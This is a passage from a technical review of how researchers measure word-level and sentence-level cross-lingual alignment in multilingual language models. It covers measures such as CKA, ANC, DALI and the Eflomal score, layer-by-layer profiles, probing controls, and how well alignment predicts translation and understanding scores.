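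This test is easier than dictionary retrieval because the model has to pick the match for "fast" from only six French words, rather than from thousands as in the experiment of Gaschi and colleagues. A model could have a low error rate even if it placed "rapide" far from "fast", as long as the other words in the sentence were even further away. But a decoder also has to find the right word within a sentence when it translates, so this test may be closer to what translation requires.

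### Similarity between sets of word pairs

Once the words are paired, a researcher can compare the two languages as whole sets. *Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, does this by checking whether the English words relate to one another as their French counterparts do. For n word pairs, the researcher first subtracts the average English vector from each English vector and does the same for French. K(i, j) is then the dot product of English words i and j, and L(i, j) is that of their French translations. The score is

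CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √(Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)²),

where each sum runs over all combinations of i and j. It ranges from 0 to 1. If "fast" is near "quick" and far from "cucumber" in English, and "rapide" is near "vite" and far from "concombre" in French, the two tables of dot products will agree and CKA will be high. It does not matter whether "fast" is anywhere near "rapide".

CKA therefore works even for two models with no shared coordinates, such as the separate English and French models of Zhou and colleagues. They matched words with SimAlign. As a control, they shuffled one side so that each sentence was paired with one that was not its translation. Across 36 language pairs, the average CKA for words at the last layer was .38 with the correct pairing and .03 after shuffling. The control is necessary because, as Zhou and colleagues note, CKA can rise with model size, and a few directions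 with a lot of variation can dominate it.

A low CKA can be just as misleading. Del and Fishel (2022), in *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited*, trained three versions of XLM-R that differed only in where they rescaled the numbers inside each layer. With an XNLI classifier trained only on English examples, all three versions got 72 per cent right in French. In one version, sentence-level CKA was close to zero in layers 6 to 12, yet for more than half of the English sentences in those layers, the French translation was the nearest of 10,000 candidates.

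### Alignability of the tokeniser

The remaining word-level measure, described in *Beyond Literal Token Overlap*, needs only a model's tokeniser. Researchers split parallel text into tokens and train eflomal on up to 300,000 sentence pairs to learn which tokens tend to correspond. They then run eflomal on FLORES-200 and record how well the tokens can be linked.

One measure is the share of tokens with a one-to-one counterpart in the other language. Suppose "late" has to link to "en", "ret" and "ard", and every other token in the train sentence has a one-to-one counterpart. The share is then four of the five English tokens (80 per cent) but only four of the seven French ones (57 per cent). Splitting a language's words into more fragments lowers its share, so researchers report each direction separately.

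The other result is the *Eflomal score*, the aligner's estimate of how probable its links are, averaged over the two directions. A lower score means better alignment, but Al Ali and colleagues reversed the sign so that higher is better. They also skipped the training on a larger corpus because some of their 44 languages lacked the data.

Earlier measures were based only on which tokens two languages shared. Hindi and Urdu are closely related, but these measures place them very far apart because they use different scripts. The Eflomal score can match corresponding tokens even when they look different. But it doesn't measure what a model does with those tokens, so it is relevant to the vocabulary reading of the claim and not to the other two.

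### Turning a sentence into one vector

For sentence-level alignment, the researcher has to choose a pooling method before applying any score. The plain *mean* gives each token the same weight. The *position-weighted mean*, which favours the later tokens of a decoder, gives token t the weight

w(t) = t / (1 + 2 + … + T),

where T is the number of tokens. In "The fast train is late", the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, so "late" counts five times as much as "The".

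Representing a sentence by the hidden state of its last token alone can be misleading for famous text. Kargaran and colleagues tested models on Bible verses as well as on FLORES. In one large training corpus, they found the exact verses in 92 times as many documents as the FLORES sentences. They suggest that at the end of a verse, a model may predict the next words from memorized text, so the last hidden state reflects that memorization more than the verse's meaning.

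Some researchers add a prompt to make the model condense the sentence, such as "This sentence: … means in one word:", and use the hidden state that follows. Al Ali and colleagues devised a version that again avoids English instructions. They show the model five short descriptions, each followed by the name of the thing described, and then give it the test sentence as a sixth description. They use the hidden state just before the name is due to appear as the sentence vector.

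Gaschi and colleagues ran the same retrieval test on the two kinds of sentence vector used in the conflicting mBERT studies, one the average of the token vectors and the other the vector of the special token at the start. At each method's best layer, the average matched 88.1 per cent of Chinese sentences with their English translations, and the special token matched 51.1 per cent. The study that used the special token had found that the similarity between a sentence's vector and its translation's fell in deeper layers. Gaschi and colleagues saw the same fall in Russian and English, but the similarity of unrelated sentences fell even further.

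Researchers also have to choose how to combine scores from different layers. Kargaran and colleagues report both the average MEXA score over all layers and the highest score at any layer. For Llama 3.1 8B on FLORES, the average was .40 and the highest was .65. Published scores are comparable only if the pooling, the layers and the number of candidate sentences are the same.

### Correlation between neurons

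*Average neuron-wise correlation*, or ANC, compares coordinates where cosine compares sentences. Each coordinate of a hidden state is the output of one unit, or "neuron". Del and Fishel take one neuron, record its value for every English sentence and for every translation, and calculate the Pearson correlation between the two lists. That number is 1 if the values rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship. ANC is the average size of the correlation over all d neurons:

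ANC = (1/d) Σ |corr(xⱼ, yⱼ)|,

where xⱼ lists the values of neuron j for the English sentences and yⱼ those for the translations. Suppose that a neuron has the values 10.1, 10.3 and 10.2 for three English sentences and 9.0, 9.4 and 9.2 for the French versions. The correlation is 1. Pearson correlation subtracts each list's average, so a large constant that all hidden states share has no effect.

Del and Fishel use the absolute values of the correlations because the next layer can use a negative weight to turn a negative signal into a positive one. *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the formula without absolute values, so positive and negative correlations can cancel out, and the two versions may produce different scores.

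ANC detected similarity in the deeper layers of the XLM-R version on which CKA had failed. It also separated models better in the comparison by Holmström and colleagues. OPT-6.7B, trained almost entirely on English, had a CKA score of .58, and Qwen3-8B, trained on 119 languages and dialects, had .63. Their ANC scores were .35 and .66.

ANC assumes that a given neuron, such as neuron 500, plays the same role in both languages. This is reasonable inside one model but makes no sense for two models trained separately. ANC also cannot score a single sentence, because computing a correlation takes many sentences.

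### Alignment on a single test question

*Can you map it to English?* (Ravisankar, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces the *Discriminative Alignment Index*, or DALI, to measure whether a model aligned a particular question with its English version. In the paper's example, the English premise is "I am a cat" and the possible continuations are "Meow!" and "Woof!". The French version has "Je suis un chat" with "Miaou!" and "Ouaf!". The method joins the premise to each continuation and takes the hidden state of the last token.

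DALI is 1 if each English combination is closer to its own translation than to any other French combination, and 0 otherwise. For example, the English combination with "Meow!" must be closer to the French one with "Miaou!" than to the one with "Ouaf!", and the combination with "Woof!" must be closer to the one with "Ouaf!" than to the one with "Miaou!". If the similarities were random, DALI would be 1 for about a quarter of questions with two options.

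A strict version also requires each translated pair to be closer than the two different combinations are to each other within English and within French. On a set of Hindi story-ending questions, 92.9 per cent passed the ordinary test at layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B, and 64.9 per cent passed the strict one. One story that passed only the ordinary test was about a medical student who failed an exam by one point and kept studying. The possible endings were that she gave up or that she later passed, and the model chose correctly in English but not in Hindi.

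### Why a high score at one level does not guarantee the other

For example, an English sentence might have two tokens with the hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1), while both tokens in its translation have the hidden state (.5, .5). Averaging the hidden states gives the sentence vector (.5, .5) in both languages, so the sentence vectors are identical. But each English token has a cosine of .71 with both foreign tokens, so the hidden states can't be used to tell which word translates which.

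In the other, "dog", "bites" and "man" have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and each French translation has the same vector as its English word. But if articles are left out, "Dog bites man" and "Man bites dog" both average to (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) in both languages, so the averages can't be used to match each sentence to its translation.

Position weighting would separate the two English sentences, since "man" counts three times as much as "dog" in one and a third as much in the other. But it relies on word order, which other languages use differently. The German "Den Mann beißt der Hund" means that the dog bites the man, but its words come in the order man, bites, dog. If the German words had the same three vectors as the English ones, the sentence's position-weighted mean would equal that of "Man bites dog".

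Hidden states above the lowest layer take in context, so a real model may be able to tell the two sentences apart. FastText vectors do not take in context, which hurts sentence matching. In Gaschi and colleagues' scores for Chinese and English, FastText found the right translation for 55.4 per cent of words, but averages of its word vectors matched only 1.4 per cent of sentences.

### Choosing a score

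For word-level alignment, retrieval with dictionary pairs is the most direct measure of whether a word's hidden state lies near that of its translation. CKA over word pairs is better for models trained separately. The Translation Score uses a model's attention instead of its hidden states to examine the mechanism that links words.

The values of W and S are rarely comparable. If W is measured by finding a word among 5,000 candidates and S by finding a sentence among 100, a W of .6 and an S of .9 do not show that the model aligns sentences better than words. A regression can adjust for the difference in scale, but it cannot separate the effects of W and S if both mostly reflect context.

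Al Ali and colleagues tested how well 27 combinations of scores and pooling methods predict performance on tasks. They recommend the position-weighted mean with ANC for comparing whole languages or systems, the same mean with plain cosine retrieval when each sentence needs its own score, and the Eflomal score only when a model's weights are unavailable.

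## Comparing the two levels layer by layer

In a decoder with 32 layers, researchers can compare "fast" with "rapide" at 33 points, counting the table of starting vectors, and can compare whole sentences at the same points. If word-level and sentence-level alignment support different abilities, they may also be strongest at different depths. Profiling the layers this way only observes the model, so it can show where alignment exists but not what the model does with it. Most researchers have profiled only one level. Zhou and colleagues profiled both, in models that had no opportunity to learn to translate.

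### Both levels in separately trained models

The models came from Goldfish, a family of small decoders, each trained on text in a single language. For their main comparison, Zhou and colleagues used nine of them, each with 12 layers and trained on about 1,000 megabytes of text. The nine models have different vocabularies and training text, and they share no parameters.

The table gives some of their CKA scores at the last layer, for FLORES and for BouQUET, a newer collection of parallel text. In each cell, the first number is for true translations and the second is for the shuffled control. Sentence vectors are plain averages of the token vectors.

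| | Sentences, FLORES | Words, FLORES | Sentences, BouQUET | Words, BouQUET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French | .85 / .24 | .54 / .04 | .83 / .25 | .54 / .05 |
| English–Spanish | .84 / .23 | .51 / .04 | .83 / .26 | .54 / .06 |
| English–Arabic | .80 / .24 | .40 / .04 | .60 / .21 | .37 / .06 |
| English–Japanese | .81 / .21 | .37 / .03 | .76 / .26 | .38 / .06 |

True translations score far above the control at both levels. The scores of .85 for sentences and .54 for words are on different scales, so they don't show that sentences align better than words. CKA tends to be high when there are few items relative to the number of coordinates, and any text has far fewer sentences than words. That is probably why even mismatched sentences reach .24.

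Comparing language pairs within a column is safer. On FLORES, replacing French with Japanese lowers the sentence score by .04 and the word score by .17, so word-level similarity depends much more on the language pair. Part of this difference may be an artefact of SimAlign, which supplied the word pairs and probably makes more mistakes between English and Japanese than between English and French. Word order also matters in a decoder, because Japanese puts different words before the verb than English does.

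Arabic shows the opposite pattern. The English–Arabic sentence score falls from .80 on FLORES to .60 on BouQUET, while the word score hardly changes. All eight pairs that include Arabic have sentence scores between .54 and .60 on BouQUET. The models are the same in both tests, so something about the text must have changed the sentence vectors but barely affected the word matches.

Small differences between the sentence scores deserve little weight because the paper's summary gives an average of .72 for sentences on FLORES, while the 36 values in its appendix average .79. The summary and appendix averages for words agree closely.

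For English and French, Zhou and colleagues also plotted the scores from the table of starting vectors to the last layer. Word-level and sentence-level scores both stayed nearly flat, varying much less between layers than between true and shuffled pairs. At least for these two languages, no layer aligns words but not sentences, or the reverse.

### What alignment without joint training implies

Researchers usually explain cross-lingual alignment by what the languages share inside one model, such as parameters or vocabulary, but separately trained models share neither. Stray English in the French training text could have explained the alignment instead, so Zhou and colleagues checked 5,000 lines from each corpus. At most 0.1 per cent of the sampled lines in the eight non-English corpora were English.

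They conclude that alignment can come from the structure of languages and the world people describe in them. In English, "fast" appears near "train", "car" and "slow", and "rapide" appears near their French equivalents. The results fit the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models develop increasingly similar representations as they improve. Alignment scores at both levels rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. Sentences also aligned across five larger models built by different research groups for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. The average CKA between models was .71, against .18 after shuffling.

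None of these models can translate, so if two of them have a CKA score of .54 for words, a similar score in a multilingual model is not evidence that it translates by matching words. Some of its word-level alignment may be a by-product of learning each language well.

CKA only compares the shape of two sets of vectors, however, and not their location. When Zhou and colleagues searched for each sentence's translation by cosine, using the hidden states as they were, they found it 0.2 per cent of the time. They then fitted a *Procrustes* map, which rotates (and possibly reflects) one space to fit the other without changing any distances within it. If the rows of X are English sentence vectors and the rows of Y are their French counterparts, the map W is the one that minimises

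‖XW − Y‖², subject to WᵀW = I.

After this rotation, the nearest candidate was the correct translation for an average of 88.7 per cent of test sentences across the 36 language pairs. Two maps that could also stretch the space came closer to the target vectors but found the correct translation less often (81.4 and 80.9 per cent). Stretching can change the angles that cosine depends on.

In a harder test with more candidates, retrieval after rotation peaked in layers 6 to 8, reaching 98.1 per cent for English to French at layer 8. At the last layer, the average over all pairs was 77.5 per cent. The two measures therefore gave different layer profiles for the same models.

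The same distinction between shape and location applies to tokens inside a single model. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes a model trained on two copies of English with separate vocabularies, so that every token in one copy had an exact counterpart in the other. The cosine between the starting vectors of counterparts was .012. A single linear map raised it to .560 on tokens not used to fit the map. Training on both copies had produced two spaces with similar shapes in different locations.

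That model would score close to zero on a word retrieval test using the raw vectors but high on CKA. This difference matters less if the claim about translation is read as a claim about mechanism, since attention heads can link words whose hidden states are far apart.

### Words that are spelled alike

Words with the same spelling can make word-level alignment look better than it is. The English "gift" and the German "Gift", which means poison, are false friends. If the tokeniser gives them the same token, they start with identical vectors and look perfectly aligned at that point.

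In *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing*, Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty (2025) tested whether models can separate spelling from meaning. They gave five models pairs of words, one English and the other French, German or Spanish, and asked whether they meant the same thing. Some pairs were *cognates*, which resemble each other and share a meaning. Others were translations with different spellings, and the rest were false friends, which look alike but differ in meaning. Guessing would be right half the time.

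| | Cognates | Other translations | False friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 99.4 | 65.1 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3 | 94.6 | 72.5 | 24.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 94.2 | 71.6 | 29.1 |

These three models mostly treated similar spelling as a sign of the same meaning. Llama 2 did slightly better than chance on false friends, at 55 per cent. BLOOMZ reached 90 per cent, but only because it rejected almost every pair, including most of the true translations.

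In a second test, Tanwar and colleagues told the models which language a word was in and asked them to choose between two definitions. The models no longer did better on cognates. Llama 3.1, for example, chose correctly for 73.5 per cent of Spanish cognates and 72.3 per cent of Spanish false friends. The models therefore had about as much information on the meaning of false friends as on that of cognates, but did not use it well when comparing two words. Both tests used the models' answers, so they cannot show which layer the problem is in.

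In *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a small Dutch–English decoder, which differed in whether words with the same spelling shared one vocabulary entry or had a separate entry for each language. They compared words that mean the same in both languages, such as "winter", with false friends such as "brand", which is Dutch for "fire". They averaged each word's hidden states over 500 Dutch sentences and over 500 English ones, then measured the cosine between the two averages after correcting for anisotropy.

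The cosine depended on whether the word had a shared entry, and meaning made little difference. "Brand" looked similar in the two languages if it had one entry, and "winter" looked dissimilar if it had two. The results were very similar at layer 5 and layer 12, the last layer. Sharing an entry also made words with either kind of overlap easier to predict than comparable words that exist in only one language, mainly because the model had seen the shared entry more often.

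These models were small, and three quarters of their training text was Dutch, so larger models may separate the two meanings of "brand" better. Even so, a word-level score that includes many names, numbers and cognates may partly measure shared spelling. Scoring identically spelled pairs separately would show how much they affect the result.

### Similar starting vectors, different hidden states

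Even a good match between starting vectors may not last through the layers. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (*Double Trouble*, 2026) studied this within English. They trained 40 decoders with the same design, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight other languages, such as Chinese or French. Using 3,000 common English words, they rotated each English-only model's space to match a bilingual model's, then compared how the two models represented 1,000 other English concepts.

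The comparison used 50 scales with a word at each end. On a scale from red to white, for instance, a bilingual model might place "wedding dress" closer to red than the English-only model does. Training runs differ by chance, so Mukherjee and colleagues subtracted the average difference between English-only models trained from different random seeds. The remaining difference was .014 for starting vectors and .386 for hidden states. On average, it was largest in the middle layers and smaller but still present in the last ones. It also remained when both models had seen the same amount of English.

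The size of the effect depends on the measure. Mukherjee and colleagues also compared each concept's 25 nearest neighbours in the two models. By that measure, the extra difference was smaller for hidden states (.015) than for starting vectors (.029), which reverses the earlier order. The second language may have shifted concepts along particular scales without much changing which concepts lie close together.

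The experiment compares English with English, so it doesn't directly test translations. But it gives a reason not to judge word-level alignment from the vocabulary table alone. "Fast" and "rapide" could start close together but relate quite differently to other words by the middle layers, where many studies find that sentences align best.

### Where each level is strongest

Sentence-level alignment in decoders is weaker at the bottom and at the very top, by several measures. In the 16-layer bilingual models of *Alignment without Transfer*, MEXA rose with depth and dropped at the last layer. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) measures how far parallel sentences have the same nearest neighbours in both languages, and reports a peak in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B for English paired with Italian, Dutch, Japanese and Korean. In *From Neurons to Semantics* (2025), a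 score based on individual neurons was lowest in the bottom and top layers.

A likely explanation is that the lower layers still have to process the words of a particular language, and the top layers have to choose the next word.

The peak also depends on which tokens a researcher examines. *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval* (2025) describes a test where Llama 3.1 8B had to find the answer to a question in a passage. The hidden states of the question were most similar to their English equivalents about a third of the way up the model. At the last token before the answer, similarity reached a plateau about halfway up and stayed there. Averaging all the tokens would blur these two patterns together.

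*Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), a study of encoders, states instead that alignment is stronger in deeper layers. The type of model could explain the difference, since an encoder does not have to produce a next word. The choice of measure could also contribute, as with Zhou and colleagues, whose CKA scores stayed flat across layers while their retrieval scores peaked.

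Fewer studies have compared layers on word alignment than on sentence alignment. *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (2026) reports a search for the layer whose hidden states best link words to their translations. Earlier studies had found that the last layer often does worse than the middle ones. On whole documents, the best layer scored more than 25 F1 points higher than the last. The best layer also tended to be later for document pairs than for sentence pairs, perhaps because a long text has many similar words and the model needs more context to tell them apart.

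Words and sentences may therefore both align best somewhere before the last layer, which doesn't support the idea that they align at different depths. But the evidence is limited. Gaschi and colleagues scored both levels at every layer of mBERT, which cannot translate on its own, and Zhou and colleagues used monolingual models. For multilingual decoders, which can translate, the word and sentence results come from different studies with different measures. A direct test would score dictionary pairs and whole sentences from the same FLORES text at every layer of a model such as Llama.

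### Reading the language from a hidden state

Alignment scores measure what "fast" and "rapide" have in common, and a probe can measure one difference between them, their language. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Language Directions in Multilingual LLMs*, trained such probes on the layers of six decoders for English, Spanish, Chinese, French and German. An earlier version of the study, *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (Kim and Lee, 2025), reports using 5,000 training sentences and 2,500 test sentences per language from XNLI, and giving the probe only the hidden state of each sentence's last token.

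The probes for Llama 3.1 8B were right 20 per cent of the time on the starting vectors, the same as guessing among five languages, and 99.8 per cent of the time after the first layer. Across the six models, the average gain from that layer was between 73.5 and 80.7 percentage points. Accuracy mostly stayed high in later layers, but it fell for Chinese in GPT-OSS-20B, from 96.9 per cent after the first layer to 59.2 per cent at the last.

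The jump probably has more to do with the choice of the last token than with the model. If sentences in all five languages end in the same token, such as an end marker, its starting vector contains no information about the language. The first layer then adds information from the rest of the sentence. A probe given the average of all the starting vectors in a sentence would probably have done well even before the first layer, since "rapide" and "fast" have different starting vectors.

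Kim and Lee also compared the probes with the vocabulary. A probe learns a direction for each language, and they assigned every vocabulary entry to the language whose direction was most similar to the entry's vector. They then recorded the layer at which each language had its largest share of the vocabulary. In Llama 3.1, this layer was near the bottom for English, French and Chinese, about 70 per cent of the way up for Spanish, and at the top for German. Other models had different orders. In two models, the largest shares averaged more than 48 per cent.

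These peaks do not show where languages share words, because the method divides the vocabulary among the languages. It could assign "house" and "Haus" to different languages at every layer even if their vectors were close together. The division also did not match the real languages well. Of the entries assigned to German in Llama 3.1, only 0.4 per cent were recognisably German, but the test for this relied on special letters and accents, so it would have missed a word like "Haus".

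Chinese entries are easier to recognise, and Kim and Lee found a larger difference for them. In models trained on a substantial amount of Chinese, an average of 16.4 per cent of the entries assigned to Chinese were Chinese, compared with 3.9 per cent in models trained mostly on English. They attribute this to the training text, but the first group's vocabularies may also simply contain more Chinese entries.

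A model can clearly mark a word's language and still align the word with its translation. Suppose "fast" has the hidden state (3, 1, .5), "rapide" has (3, 1, −.5), and the third number is positive for every English word and negative for every French one. A probe could always identify the language from the third number alone, yet the cosine between the two hidden states is .95. Hämmerl and colleagues therefore caution against using language identification to measure alignment. A model whose hidden states gave no clue to the language would meet a stricter standard than strong alignment, but it would lack information it needs.

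### What a probe can show

A successful probe shows that a classifier can extract information from a hidden state, but it does not show that the model uses that information. Llama's middle layers might mark a sentence as French because later layers use the mark to choose the output language, or the mark might be left over from the input. The probe would be equally accurate in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to remove or change the mark and see whether the output changed.

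A probe may also learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the hidden states. For example, if the hidden states only identify each word, a powerful probe trained to label parts of speech could memorise that "train" is a noun and "arrive" is a verb. It would then score well even if the model did not represent parts of speech.

The usual check is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. The researcher gives each word a random label and keeps it the same wherever the word occurs, so "train" might always be a 3 and "arrive" always a 1. The model cannot have represented these labels, since the researcher has only just invented them. A probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label. The difference between the two scores is the probe's *selectivity*:

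selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

If a probe scores 95 per cent on parts of speech and 92 per cent on random labels, the first score is weak evidence about the model. If the scores are 94 and 60 per cent, most of the probe's success on parts of speech must come from something in the hidden states beyond the identity of the words.

Kim and Lee report no control task. They did train a more powerful probe, and in five of the six models it was on average within half a point of the simple one, so the result does not depend on a complicated classifier. But even a simple probe on Llama 3.1 8B has about 20,000 parameters to fit to 25,000 training sentences. A suitable control would give each distinct final word a random label from one to five and train the same probe on those labels. This seems unlikely to overturn the main result, because languages differ in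 so many ways that a classifier should separate them easily. The control would be more useful for checking small differences between layers or models.

The rotation that Zhou and colleagues fitted between models raises the same concern. It is not a classifier, but they trained it on several thousand sentence pairs, and a sufficiently flexible map might create a correspondence that the models lack. This is unlikely, because they tested the map on sentences it had not been fitted to, and the rigid rotation found more translations than the flexible maps did. The linear map between two copies of English passed a similar test on new tokens. In both cases the correspondence already existed, but a model cannot benefit from it without such a map among its own components.

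## Does alignment predict translation and understanding scores?

Layer profiles show how much alignment a model has, but not whether that alignment improves its performance. A simple way to look for a link is to calculate the Pearson correlation between alignment scores and test scores across the languages of one model.

Testing the claim about word matches requires both a word-level score, W, and a sentence-level score, S. Almost every researcher who has calculated these correlations measured only sentence-level alignment, so the results apply mostly to S and hardly at all to W. They also show how hard it is to separate translation from understanding by comparing languages.

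### Understanding tests

Kargaran and colleagues created MEXA to estimate how well a model works in languages that have no test of their own. They checked it with nine models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families on Belebele and on translated versions of MMLU, which covers academic subjects, and ARC, which covers school science. All three tests are multiple-choice. Scores varied widely between languages. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, answered 88 per cent of Belebele questions correctly in English and an average of 57 per cent in the other languages. Across languages, the correlation between MEXA and the test scores averaged .90. Kargaran and colleagues did not test translation.

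Their public leaderboard uses the correlation to estimate a model's score in each language, by adjusting its English test score according to that language's alignment. This is reasonable even if alignment does not cause good performance, because an estimate only requires the two to be correlated. The claim about word matches is different because it is about what a model depends on.

*From Neurons to Semantics* uses a score based on which neurons are active while a model reads a sentence. It reports that this score has a correlation of .96 with the same three tests and .85 with cross-lingual transfer. One of the transfer tests trained models on XNLI in one language and tested them in others.

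Transfer can also happen without training, when a prompt contains worked examples in one language and a question in another. Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, tested this with six small models, seven tasks and up to 18 languages in every combination. CKA between the two languages' sentence vectors predicted the results much better than similarity in grammar, sounds or ancestry did, although its strength varied between models and tasks. Examples in the language of the question worked best in only about 24 per cent of cases.

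Al Ali and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of scores. They combined five ways of pooling a sentence with five alignment scores, then added DALI (on the last token only) and the Eflomal score, for 27 variants in total. They calculated each variant for 44 languages in six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 14B, Gemma 3 12B and Ministral 3 14B. For every variant based on hidden states, they used the layer with the highest alignment.

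The table gives the correlation for the best of the 27 variants in each case. The first two rows use each language's alignment with English. The other two rows are for translation, scored with chrF.

| | Qwen3 base | Qwen3 tuned | Gemma 3 base | Gemma 3 tuned | Ministral 3 base | Ministral 3 tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIB-200 (topics) | .82 | .86 | .71 | .68 | .98 | .97 |
| Belebele (reading) | .92 | .95 | .70 | .85 | .97 | .96 |
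| Translation, source–English alignment | .82 | .82 | .67 | .78 | .88 | .63 |
| Translation, source–target alignment | .59 | .63 | .70 | .76 | .81 | .43 |

These figures somewhat overstate how well alignment predicts scores, because they use the best variant for each model, which differs between models and can't be known in advance. For SIB-200 and base Qwen3, the correlations for the hidden-state variants ranged from .19 to .82. On Belebele, DALI had a correlation of .81 with the scores of tuned Qwen3 but only .13 with those of tuned Gemma. A researcher who tried only one variant could have found a strong or a weak correlation, depending on the variant and the model.

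Two other details affect the first two rows. Ministral did worst in Amharic on both tests, and one outlier can raise a Pearson correlation considerably. The SIB-200 instructions were also in English, unlike those for the other tasks. The best pooling method was often the one with an English prompt, and Al Ali and colleagues suspect that this method partly measures how well a model follows English instructions about foreign text.

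### Translation and the role of English

For translation, Al Ali and colleagues had to choose which languages to measure alignment between. For a model translating Italian into Arabic, the obvious choice is Italian and Arabic. But a model trained mostly on English might go through something close to English on the way, so Italian's alignment with English could matter more. They cite earlier work on Llama 2, whose middle layers often pointed to the English word during translation between two other languages.

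chrF scores are comparable only within one target language, so they took one target at a time, calculated the correlation across the source languages, and averaged the results over all targets. Alignment between source and English predicted the scores better than alignment between source and target in five of the six models. The gap was largest in Qwen3, at .82 against .59 for the base version. Base Gemma was the exception, at .67 against .70.

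They also tested whether source–target alignment adds anything to source–English alignment, using a weighted average of the two:

α × A(source, English) + (1 − α) × A(source, target),

where A is the alignment score and α is whichever weight between 0 and 1 gives the highest correlation. For Qwen3 and Ministral, the best mixture was no more than .2 percentage points better than source–English alignment alone. For Gemma, source–target alignment received most of the weight, and the correlation rose from .67 to .76 in the base version and from .78 to .83 in the tuned one. Gemma was also the best translator of the three. But when Al Ali and colleagues applied the same weights to translations of BouQUET, the gain shrank to about 5 points for base Gemma and disappeared for the tuned version.

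They see the results as new evidence that models use English as a pivot, but the fixed target language suggests a simpler explanation. If every translation is into Arabic, the scores mainly rank the source languages by how well the model reads them. These models know English best, so a language's alignment with English is a good indicator of how well the model reads that language. Its alignment with Arabic also depends on how well the model represents Arabic, so it is a noisier indicator. This would produce the same pattern even in a model that never went through English. The explanation also fits Brinton and colleagues' finding that one source score and one target score per language explain most of the variation in translation quality.

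The result makes it less likely that a model relies on direct word matches between the source and target languages. The model could still match Italian words with English ones and English words with Arabic ones. The result also gives no direct evidence about whether the matches are between words at all, since every hidden-state score in the study compares whole sentences.

### Comparing translations into different languages

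Al Ali and colleagues could not examine the alignment between English and the target language while keeping the target fixed, because that alignment would be the same for every translation. To vary the target, they needed a score comparable across languages such as Italian and Chinese. They used *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), which measures how much more probable a translation becomes under the model when it is given the source sentence.

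If x is the source sentence, y its translation and n the number of tokens in the translation, then

PMI = (log p(y | x) − log p(y)) / n.

The first term is the log-probability that the model gives the translation after five example translations and the source sentence. For the second, the prompt contains only the target-language halves of the same five examples, which show the language and style but not the meaning of the source sentence. Suppose the tokens of "Le train rapide est en retard" have an average log-probability of −0.4 after the English sentence and −2.9 without it, so the PMI is 2.5. If the model could not interpret the source, the two averages would be nearly equal and the PMI would be close to 0.

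A writing system that makes text harder to predict should affect both terms of PMI, so most of its influence should cancel out. In base Gemma and base Ministral, PMI and chrF correlated at about .96 within a target language. In tuned Gemma, the correlation was .26 on FLORES and .79 on BouQUET. Al Ali and colleagues suggest that tuned Gemma may have seen FLORES in training, which would have made the translations probable even without their sources.

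They caution that they cannot prove PMI to be independent of the target language. One possible weakness is that PMI is divided by the number of tokens. Suppose that seeing the source raises a word's log-probability by 6. If the word is one token, the average is 6 per token. If the tokeniser splits it into three pieces, the second and third may be easy to guess from the first with or without the source, and the average could be as low as 2. A language that the tokeniser cuts into small pieces could therefore have a lower PMI for equally good translations.

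Al Ali and colleagues then compared all language pairs at once, with a weighted average of three alignments:

α × A(source, English) + β × A(English, target) + (1 − α − β) × A(source, target).

The best mixtures correlated with PMI at between .68 and .91. The weight on source–target alignment was at most 12 per cent, and zero in three of the six models. The paper concludes that the two alignments with English contain most of the information about translation quality.

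A weight of zero is weak evidence that an alignment doesn't matter, because the three alignments are closely related. In tuned Qwen3, a language's alignment with English correlated at .92 with its average alignment with all the other languages, when measured by the combination that Al Ali and colleagues recommend. When two predictors carry nearly the same information, the fitting procedure can give all the weight to the slightly better one, even if the other also matters.

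### Related languages and the tokeniser

Translating Czech into Slovak through English makes little sense, so Al Ali and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven pairs of closely related languages: Czech and Slovak, Spanish and Catalan, Afrikaans and Dutch, Latvian and Lithuanian, Turkish and Azerbaijani, Danish and Norwegian, and Urdu and Hindi. The weights reversed, with source–target alignment receiving 88 per cent in base Qwen3 and 84 per cent in the other two base models. The correlations were .85, .77 and .90.

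Direct matches may well matter more between languages that share most of their words. But the analysis has only 14 data points, one for each direction of each pair, and the search covered 351 mixtures of weights, in steps of 4 percentage points, with up to 27 variants of each. The best of several thousand correlations on 14 points will be high even if the true relationship is weak. Al Ali and colleagues did not check these weights on a second set of texts, although they did so for the main analysis. They also warn that shared tokens may distort both PMI and chrF for related languages.

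In this small test, the Eflomal score was the best predictor for Gemma. It is the study's only word-level measure, but it measures the tokeniser and not the hidden states, so it is relevant only to the vocabulary reading of the claim. The table gives its correlations for the base models.

| | Qwen3 | Gemma 3 | Ministral 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIB-200 | .17 | .50 | .45 |
| Belebele | .50 | .24 | .53 |
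| Translation, source–English | .62 | .65 | .63 |
| Translation, source–target | .15 | .53 | .30 |

The Eflomal score is generally a much weaker predictor than the best hidden-state scores, although in base Gemma its .65 for translation is close to their .67. In all three models it predicts translation better than either understanding test, as one would expect from the claim, but only when it measures the match between the source language and English. If translation depends on the vocabulary, the match between the tokens the model reads and the tokens it has to write should matter most, but it is the weaker predictor in every model.

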